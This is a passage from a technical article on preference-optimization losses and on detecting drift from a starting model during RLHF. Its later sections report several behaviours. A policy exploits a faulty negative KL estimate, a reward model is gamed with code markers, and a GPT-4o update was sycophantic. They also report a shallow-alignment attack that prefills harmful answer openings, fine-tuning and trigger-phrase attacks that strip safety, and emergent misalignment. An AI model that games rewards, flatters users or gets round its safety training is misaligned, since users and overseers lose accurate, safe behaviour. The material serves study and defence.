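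A likelihood term on preferred responses does not bound the reverse KL, because the policy can give the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and spread the other 0.99 over any other responses. If the term uses samples from the reference instead, it bounds the forward KL, which still allows the policy to occasionally produce outputs that the reference would not. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a likelihood term to DPO does not give the kind of guarantee they prove for χPO, unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

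If the reference model is updated during training, nothing in the loss limits the policy's total change from the original model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes TR-DPO, which either copies the policy into the reference at intervals or blends the two models' parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the blend as α · policy + (1 − α) · reference. After a full copy, every margin returns to zero and every loss to 0.693. If the change in the worked example were then repeated, the preferred response's probability would fall to 0.0001, and the loss would again be 0.489.

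A moving reference may still improve training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that it reduces overoptimization. *sDPO* (2024) trains in stages with increasingly aligned reference models. In its preliminary tests, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on preferences worked better as the reference than a stronger general model with 70 billion parameters.

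Yuan and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can also constrain DPO too much. Suppose the reference makes the preferred response e⁻³ times as likely as the rejected one, and training has raised the policy's ratio to e⁻¹. At β = 1, the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected response. They therefore ignore the reference on pairs that it ranks wrongly. This improved scores on instruction-following benchmarks by an average of 41.2 percent relative to DPO.

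However, the small gradient may be correct. If the true reward gap is 2, the intended optimum at β = 1 has this same ratio of e⁻¹. Ignoring the reference on such pairs favors correct rankings over closeness to the reference, and it adds no limit on responses outside the data.

Early stopping leaves the loss unchanged and limits drift by shortening training. In Huang and colleagues' runs at β = 0.05, stopping DPO after one pass instead of four raised the win rate from 38.0 to 55.8 percent. Training for a fixed number of passes reduces drift but doesn't cap it. Early stopping can cap the average KL on the tested prompts, up to sampling error, if the developer samples from the policy, estimates its KL from the original model, and keeps only checkpoints below a limit.

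## Preference losses without a reference model

In DPO's loss, the reference model contributes only one constant per preference pair. SimPO, CPO and ORPO, three preference losses from 2024, omit that constant. They have no term for divergence from the starting model, so the loss function is the same whichever model training starts from. Any limit on how far the policy moves must come from the data or the training procedure.

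### Three losses, term by term

Let π(y) be the policy's probability for response y, and let a(y) be its average log-probability per token, log π(y) divided by the number of tokens. The losses for one pair are

- SimPO: −log σ( β · [a(preferred) − a(rejected)] − γ ),
- CPO: −log σ( β · [log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)] ) − log π(preferred),
- ORPO: −a(preferred) − λ · log σ( log-odds(preferred) − log-odds(rejected) ).

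*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the average log-probability because it is close to the quantity that guides text generation. In DPO, a long response has a low probability under both the trained model and the reference, so the log-ratio partly cancels the effect of length. SimPO has no reference model and divides by length instead. Without this division, its models wrote long, repetitive text.

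Training can keep widening the weighted gap between the two responses after it reaches the margin γ, because the loss there is still 0.693 and the pair's gradient still has half its maximum weight. In one run, β was 2 and γ was 1.6, so the gap reached the margin at 0.8 nats per token. For two 300-token responses, the preferred one must then be e²⁴⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. The policy can reach this ratio with almost no KL from the starting model, by making the rejected response rarer, or with a very large KL, and the loss is the same in both cases.

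Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) designed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They start from the DPO loss and make the reference model uniform, so the two reference terms cancel. They also prove that the resulting loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal policy that matches the preferred responses. The bound therefore doesn't concern distance from the starting model.

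A uniform reference would change the objective considerably. KL(policy ‖ uniform) is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty would only encourage variety. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and β is 0.455. The optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.0002 if the reference is the starting model and 0.09 if it is uniform.

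CPO's second term, the likelihood term, comes from a divergence constraint. Xu and colleagues require KL(preferred data ‖ policy) to stay below a small constant, then replace this cap with the likelihood term at a fixed weight. The constraint keeps the policy close to the preferred data, regardless of the starting model.

ORPO adds a preference term, based on the odds of each response, to ordinary supervised training. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p = exp(a(y)) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found that supervised training on preferred responses also made rejected ones more likely, so they added the odds term to counter this. A developer can apply ORPO directly to a pretrained model that doesn't yet follow instructions, in which case staying close to the starting model would defeat the purpose. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO, like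 CPO, has a supervised term and no reference model, but that ORPO normalizes for length.

Several earlier losses have a similar form. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF and RRHF, which combine a likelihood term with a ranking term that becomes zero once the better response leads by enough. For RRHF, any lead in average log-probability is enough. Once the ranking term is zero, only the likelihood term changes the policy.

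### What a likelihood term limits

In the DPO section's example, the preferred response's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the rejected response's from 0.01 to 0.00001. If each response has ten tokens, the losses change as follows.

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | 5.30 | 7.40 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

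SimPO favours this change, and CPO opposes it. ORPO opposes it only when λ is small enough for the likelihood term to dominate.

As with the likelihood term added to DPO, the preferred responses' log-probability can fall only by a limited amount on average if the total loss doesn't rise. The limit is 0.693 nats for CPO and 0.693 · λ nats per token for ORPO. With ORPO at λ = 0.1, a 300-token response could still lose about 21 nats.

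These limits apply only to the preferred responses in the data. They don't restrict how the policy divides the remaining probability or what it does on other prompts.

A likelihood term can also cause drift from the starting model. If another model wrote a preferred response that has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ under the starting model, the term is smallest when the policy always gives that response, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is then 50 nats. Hong and colleagues found that models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO.

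The likelihood term pulls the policy away from the starting model less strongly when the preferred response is the best of five samples from that model. The term then penalizes KL(best-of-5 ‖ policy), and the best-of-5 distribution is within 0.81 nats of the starting model.

### What holds drift down in practice

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low measured KL to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and language models' ability to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. They also trained for only one pass over the data, after preliminary tests of up to three.

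One pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 updates. The Adam optimizer typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update, so at a peak rate of 0.000001, a parameter can move by roughly 0.0005 at most. But parameter changes of the same size can have small or large effects on the outputs.

Meng and colleagues varied the learning rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after users reported that the released model had become worse at other tasks. The table gives the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

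| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 lowered scores by almost 20 points in mathematics and 7 in general knowledge, while the chat score rose. Gemma-2-9B showed no such drops at rates up to 0.000001, so the safe range may differ between models.

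Some of the runs also used responses sampled from the starting model. For each prompt, a ranking model chose the best and worst of five. Both responses in a pair are then ones the starting model would typically produce, but Razin and colleagues' chat models still refused less often after training on their own responses.

All these measures affect the path of training, but none limits how far the policy is from the starting model at the optimum. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, so a longer run or a higher learning rate can move the policy further in the same direction. Early stopping also affects the path, and a developer who uses it to cap the KL still needs the starting model to measure the KL.

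### The measured KL and the benchmark results

Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model under SimPO and DPO at several values of β, and described SimPO's as "reasonably small". Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO at high β. They acknowledged that, without explicit regularization, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate.

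The KL was measured on held-out preferred responses, not on the policy's own. Suppose training makes the policy begin half its answers with a phrase that the starting model never uses and the preferred responses don't contain. The measurement would miss any divergence after that phrase. A small value is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stayed close to the starting model on its own responses.

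SimPO's benchmark gains were consistent. In four settings with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, it beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions. MMLU scores never fell by more than 1.5 points from the starting model's. Mathematics suffered more, as the GSM8K scores show. (The prompt format differs from the one in the learning-rate comparison.)

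| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

DPO lost slightly more mathematical ability than SimPO in two of the four settings, so its reference constants don't reliably protect that ability. The losses with a likelihood term did better in most settings. A more direct test was to add such a term to SimPO in a version of the last setting with better-ranked data. This preserved more mathematical ability, raising the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1, but it lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that doesn't measure that ability, from 53.7 to 41.4.

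### Comparisons on matched data

Two later studies trained DPO and SimPO on the same data as their own methods, POWER-DL and HyPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model and prompts | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 31.5 (POWER-DL) |
| Llama 3 instruct, HelpSteer2 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 47.2 (POWER-DL) |
| Llama 3 base, UltraFeedback | 22.5 | 24.4 | 27.0 (POWER-DL) |
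| Llama 3 instruct, UltraFeedback | 44.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 (POWER-DL) |
| Mistral base, UltraFeedback | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 (HyPO) |
| Mistral instruct, UltraFeedback | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 (HyPO) |
| Llama 3 base, UltraFeedback | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 (HyPO) |
| Llama 3 instruct, UltraFeedback | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 (HyPO) |

SimPO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. In the other, DPO also led on Arena-Hard, 38.4 to 26.8. The HyPO study, using the same starting model and prompts, found SimPO slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the data and tuning.

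### POWER: closeness to the data

Rashidinejad and Tian developed POWER in December 2024 to reduce reward hacking caused by misleading labels. They prove that SimPO, like DPO and IPO, fails in an example where a bad response that is rare in the data wins a comparison by chance.

They also construct the opposite case. The starting model is already the best available, but its good response rarely appears in the data and loses a comparison by chance. With a probability of about 10 percent, DPO and SimPO lower the model's mean reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a likelihood term to DPO doesn't prevent this.

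POWER maximizes the reward plus a form of entropy that gives less weight to longer responses. Its practical loss resembles SimPO's, but adds a likelihood term and replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the two responses' lengths. This loss solves the first example because the good response there is preferred many times and the bad one only once, so the likelihood term favours the good one. With 100 comparisons, any weight above 0.05 on that term is enough.

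The likelihood term can't help in the second example, because the good response appears only as a rejected one. POWER loses more than 0.2 there. Its general guarantee compares the trained policy with policies that the data cover well, so it doesn't protect good behaviour that the starting model has but the data lack.

POWER-DL addresses this by gradually moving each label during training towards the value at which its pair would have no gradient. The label of a rarely compared pair reaches that value before the policy has moved much, while for common pairs the policy learns the preference first. This restores some closeness to the starting model without a reference model in the loss. Rashidinejad and Tian prove the different effects on rare and common pairs for a simple model in which every response has its own parameter, which isn't true of language models. In the four experiments, changing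 the labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### HyPO: a conditional reference

HyPO (Yuan et al., 2026) ignores the reference model on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. It replaces the reference's log-probability gap between the two responses with zero whenever that gap is negative.

HyPO's scores in the table also depend on two additions, a reference model already trained with SimPO and a fixed extra margin. For the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Removing both additions reduced that gain by 4.2 points, so the conditional rule accounts for only about half of it. With the extra margin but the ordinary reference model, HyPO scored 29.3 and 45.3, slightly below SimPO's 30.7 and 46.0.

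These results support using a better reference more than they support staying close to the original model, because SimPO had already moved the new reference away from its starting point without limiting how far.

### For and against the reference

One argument for dropping the reference model is that keeping the policy close to a poor one preserves that model's mistakes. In SimPO's Mistral base setting, a smaller β gave better chat scores despite a higher KL divergence, and Meng and colleagues suspect the reference was too weak to be worth following. Stronger references reduce this problem but don't remove it. Yuan and colleagues found that even a SimPO-trained reference misranked about 45 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs.

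But the reference model sometimes disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may then amplify the error.

Saving time and memory is a weaker reason to drop the reference model. SimPO cut training time by about 20 percent and peak memory by about 10 percent compared with a standard DPO implementation. Most of this saving disappears if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can then use as little memory as SimPO.

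A third argument is that DPO trains the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, while generation uses the policy's probabilities alone. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. However, the intended optimum can also rank a pair this way, as an example in the section on DPO showed.

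Dropping the reference removes the starting model from the loss entirely. The learning-rate results show how much then depends on tuning, and POWER's second example shows how a good starting model can deteriorate. But DPO fails in that example too, and its loss doesn't bound the KL either. The reference gives DPO a separate target for each pair, which provides much less protection than an enforced KL penalty would.

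The published comparisons use the same data for each method but don't match divergence, so they can't establish whether SimPO does better because of its objective or because it moves the policy further from the starting model. A better test would start from the same model and train it with SimPO, DPO, and SimPO plus a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. It would then compare human judgements and other abilities at equal KL(policy ‖ starting model), on prompts both inside and outside the training data. If SimPO still did better at equal KL, the advantage would come from its objective. If it did better only at a higher KL, the reference model was limiting useful change. Repeating the test with weak and strong starting models, and with several passes over the data, would show when that limit helps.

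## Drift that the logged divergence did not show

Comparing methods at equal KL requires a reliable KL figure, but training software usually logs only an average. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, for example, logs the mean KL between the policy and the reference policy. That mean can look acceptable after a large change if the software averages over the wrong samples, or if the change affects only a few tokens or only prompts outside the training set. Some recent runs have no reference policy to compare with.

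### Negative estimates of KL

The average of k1, the sampled log-ratio, equals KL(policy ‖ reference) only if the software draws tokens from the same probabilities that it then scores. Text generators often alter those probabilities. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens, and a minimum-length setting forbids the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If q is the distribution the software really samples from, the average becomes

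E_q[ log(policy / reference) ] = KL(q ‖ reference) − KL(q ‖ policy).

The difference between the two KLs on the right can be negative, even though each KL is nonnegative. A policy penalized by this estimate can therefore gain reward by moving away from its own sampler.

Suppose the reference gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.01 at every position, and the software forbids that token for the first 20 positions. Training raises its probability to 0.9 and keeps the other tokens in their old proportions. At those 20 positions, the software still draws each word with the same probability as before, but each word's log-ratio is now log(0.1/0.99) = −2.29. The table also includes an example of top-k sampling with k = 2.

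| Setting | Reference | Policy | Estimate per token | True KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | end 0.01, other tokens 0.99 | end 0.9, other tokens 0.1 | −2.29 | 3.82 |
| Top-2 sampling | A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | A 0.35, B 0.33, C 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.22 |

Over 20 tokens, the minimum-length estimate is −46 nats. At β = 0.15, the starting value in Ziegler and colleagues' code, subtracting the penalty adds 6.9 to the reward. The code scales rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so this bonus would outweigh almost anything the policy could gain by writing better text. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the real reward.

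Reading the training samples wouldn't reveal the problem, because the text hasn't changed. It would appear when someone ran the model without the minimum response length and 90 percent of its responses were empty.

In the minimum-length case, the end-of-text token has a high probability, as stated in the version of the FAQ quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*. The FAQ itself mistakenly says the probability is low. The quoted version also includes a case involving padding. If the software also scores the padding tokens that follow a finished response, the policy can gain reward by making those tokens less likely.

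*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Hugging Face, 2023) reports that Ziegler and colleagues' code avoided the problem by sampling from the full distribution and always continuing to a fixed length. Their method for adjusting β would not have helped, since it lowers β whenever the measured KL is below the target. k3 can't be negative and is 6.6 per token in the minimum-length example, so a k3 penalty in the reward would discourage the change, though its value would still be wrong.

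*Unstable PPO training*, a forum post, reports an estimate far below zero in ordinary training. A user training a small Gemma model to answer questions saw a KL of −5,530 and an average probability ratio of 2.4 quadrillion. The library warned that the generation settings might be wrong, and the run then failed with invalid numbers. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. Nobody in the thread established the cause, so the case doesn't show that the policy had learned to exploit the estimate. But an alarm set only for values above 10, the top of Hugging Face's recommended range, would not have flagged this run.

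Negative values for individual tokens are normal, so only a persistently negative average over many responses is a warning sign.

Hugging Face also suggests that overly large early updates might cause negative KL. With the same settings, PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer moved the policy much further than the original code's version. The mean probability ratio barely differed (1.011 with PyTorch's version against 1.005 with the original), but the largest ratio was 1.81 instead of 1.23. In a larger model, the KL from the reference reached 17.5 in one run, nearly three times its target of 6. However, large updates can't make a correctly sampled average negative, so they could cause negative KL only in combination with a mismatch in sampling or scoring.

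### Changes in the first few tokens

A correctly sampled average can still hide a large change in a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured KL(chat model ‖ base model) at each position of harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how responses begin.

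The beginning of a response is often enough to make a model look safe. Llama's base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests, but starting each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1 percent without any training. A harmful beginning had the opposite effect on Llama's chat model. It gave no harmful responses under normal use, but when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0 percent of the time.

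A KL penalty during safety training wouldn't expose this. The penalty averages over contexts the policy produces, and a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer. The reward rarely covers those contexts either, which Qi and colleagues give as a reason why the effect of training stops at the opening tokens.

The shallow change is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six gradient steps. Again, the KL from the chat model was largest at the first tokens. If the rates reflect sampled responses, the data processing inequality implies an average KL of at least 3.3 nats on the harmful requests tested. Spread over 325 tokens, the length of a refusal quoted in the paper, that is only 0.010 nats per token. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful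 and nothing else changes, 3.3 nats on the harmful prompts adds 0.0033 nats to the mean over all prompts.

These are controlled experiments. Qi and colleagues plotted the KL by position, and the averages here are calculations of what a log might show, not measurements from a real run.

They also tested a remedy that restrains early tokens more than later ones. It multiplies each token's gradient by 2σ(−βₜ · log-ratio), where the log-ratio compares the token's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. If fine-tuning has raised a token's log-probability by 1 nat, the factor is 0.24 for tokens two to five, where β = 2, and 0.95 for tokens after the fifth, where β = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from Llama after fine-tuning on four datasets.

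| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary training | With the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |

The restraint lowered scores by 1.6 points on the summaries and 4.3 points on school mathematics. It slows the change at each position but never reverses it, so it does not limit KL, and longer training could still undo the protection.

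The other remedy extends safety training deeper into the response. Qi and colleagues trained the model on examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This reduced the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between tokens 20 and 100, its staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Measuring only the opening of the response would not show this difference.

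### Changes on other prompts

Drift can also appear on prompts that the average doesn't include. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no reward to exploit.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in one of four domains. The penalty compared the next-token distribution of the model being trained with the original model's at each position of the training text. It therefore measured KL only on the fine-tuning prompts, and on the dataset's answers rather than the model's own.

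The table gives the percentage of responses that another language model judged misaligned. General questions were unrelated to the training domain. In-domain questions came from that domain but were not in the training data.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with KL | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
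| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty prevented at least 90 percent of the general misalignment in every domain, although it was never computed on general questions. This is possible because all prompts share the same parameters. Some misalignment still remained above the original model's rate of 0.08 percent. Most of these figures come from single runs.

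The in-domain columns show a drawback, because a provider may want to let customers train narrow behaviour that looks undesirable elsewhere. The KL penalty hindered learning more on a synthetic task where the arithmetic operators had swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while accuracy with the KL penalty never rose above 1 percent, the same as with no training. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, training with the penalty gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (44.6 against 41.6 percent). In a small reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, a KL penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent.

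Penalizing the distance between the two models' internal activations, another way of keeping the model close, left general misalignment almost unchanged. Mixing in 5 percent carefully chosen harmless examples worked slightly better than the KL penalty and preserved the in-domain behaviour. Unlike the KL penalty, these examples covered other kinds of prompts.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite two findings by Soligo and colleagues that make staying close to the original model look less dependable as a defence. It takes a smaller change in parameters to make a model broadly misaligned than to make it misaligned in only one domain, and a model trained with a KL penalty becomes broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty.

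Even a KL measured on the general questions might not look alarming. After training on code, the share of general responses that were misaligned rose from 0.08 percent to 4.0 percent. By the data processing inequality, that rise requires a minimum average KL of only 0.12 nats. For the rise after security training, the minimum is 1.3 nats.

General questions can miss misalignment too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested two defences, further training on harmless data and adding a prompt to the harmful training examples that made the behaviour seem acceptable. Models trained in either way looked aligned on general questions but misbehaved broadly when a question contained cues from the original training. A low rate of misalignment on general questions is therefore weak evidence that such a defence has removed the misalignment.

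### Training without a reference penalty

Many reasoning runs now omit the KL penalty towards the reference policy. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO from 2025, are early examples. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* (Hu, 2025) lists DAPO among the methods that remove the constraint, and the *TRL documentation* sets β to 0 for Dr. GRPO.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives several reasons for the change. Programs that check answers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, so the policy needs less protection from reward errors. The penalty also slows learning, and GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert and colleagues measured the trade-off in TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

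A run with no KL penalty (β = 0) can still log its KL from the starting model. In Lambert's example with a 7-billion-parameter model, the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses while the reward climbed, which he describes as healthy. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no reference policy, so the training loop has no model to measure KL against.

These recipes limit the change from the rollout policy. Agents may take more than 20 turns, their responses may come from several versions of the model, and the training-inference mismatch described earlier also applies. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls trust-region control essential when training data come from a different policy. GLM-5 and Kimi remove the gradients of tokens whose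 probabilities have moved too far from the rollout policy's, as DPPO does.

The policy can still move steadily away from its starting point under such limits, as in the first section's example of forty small updates. The remaining restraints are the reward, the length of training, and reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions near the starting model.

Learned rewards are still in use, and other metrics can also look good while the policy gets worse. Flow-GRPO runs with equal task scores produced images of very different quality. *StackLlama*, a guide to training a model on programming questions and answers, describes sudden increases in reward when the policy mostly repeated the marker that opens a code block. The reward model had learned that answers with code tend to rank higher. Reading the outputs exposed the problem, which the guide says was fairly rare. In April 2025, OpenAI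 withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because the model validated almost anything users said. Lambert's *Lecture 9* says the training run had looked healthy on its metrics. Neither account gives a KL value, so both support checking outputs, but they don't show that KL failed to detect the change.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also provides evidence that average KL on the training task can be informative about other tasks. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier abilities. Forgetting followed the same curve for both methods when plotted against KL(starting model ‖ trained model) on the new task.

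The KL accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls this surprising because the measurement uses no data from the earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, of the many solutions that earn a high reward, training on the policy's own samples favours those with a low KL from the starting model. This could help explain why runs without a penalty often keep their general abilities.

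The relation between KL and forgetting was weaker in later measurements. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting and a smaller KL with reinforcement learning. But across their models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to 27 percent of the variation. They note that the earlier, stronger result came mostly from synthetic tasks. Their own KL estimates used only 100 examples, and noise in them may have weakened the correlation.

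Both studies used the forward KL, which barely increases when a model picks up rare new behaviour like that of the 1 percent policy described earlier. A low value on the new task is therefore reasonable evidence that a model has kept most of its abilities, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't learned something harmful.

### Measurements that would have exposed the drift

To address the sampling problem, developers can compute the log-ratio with the probabilities from which the software actually drew each token. Its average is KL(q ‖ reference), which can't be negative. In the minimum-length example, this average is 0.01 nats per token, which is correct for the sampled text but doesn't reflect the change in the end-of-text token. Measuring again with the planned deployment settings, which have no minimum length, would give 3.8 nats at the first position. Image generators that train with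 added noise and run without it need the same check.

Quantiles of divergence across prompts would reveal changes that affect only some requests, provided the quantile is extreme enough. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the 99th percentile can look normal after the attack on Llama. Grouping prompts by topic is more reliable, and a fixed set of harmful requests would directly show the change of at least 3.3 nats. A single response gives a noisy estimate of a prompt's divergence, so each prompt needs several responses or exact sums over the vocabulary.

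In the same attack, recording the largest token-level KL and its position would have shown that the divergence was greatest in the first tokens. This maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens examined, so comparisons between checkpoints should use the same prompts and similar response lengths. To find out whether safety training affects more than the first tokens, a developer also has to supply the beginning of a harmful answer and measure what follows.

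Detecting emergent misalignment requires held-out prompts, including some with cues from the fine-tuning data. Someone also has to judge the responses, because a misalignment rate of 4 percent can accompany a KL of 0.12 nats. If 4 percent of responses are misaligned, 75 independent samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 1 percent, the same chance requires about 300 samples.

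Developers can also use all these checks on runs without a reference penalty if they keep a copy of the starting model. The software needs to load the copy only when testing a checkpoint, so the checks don't restrict learning or add a second model to every training step.
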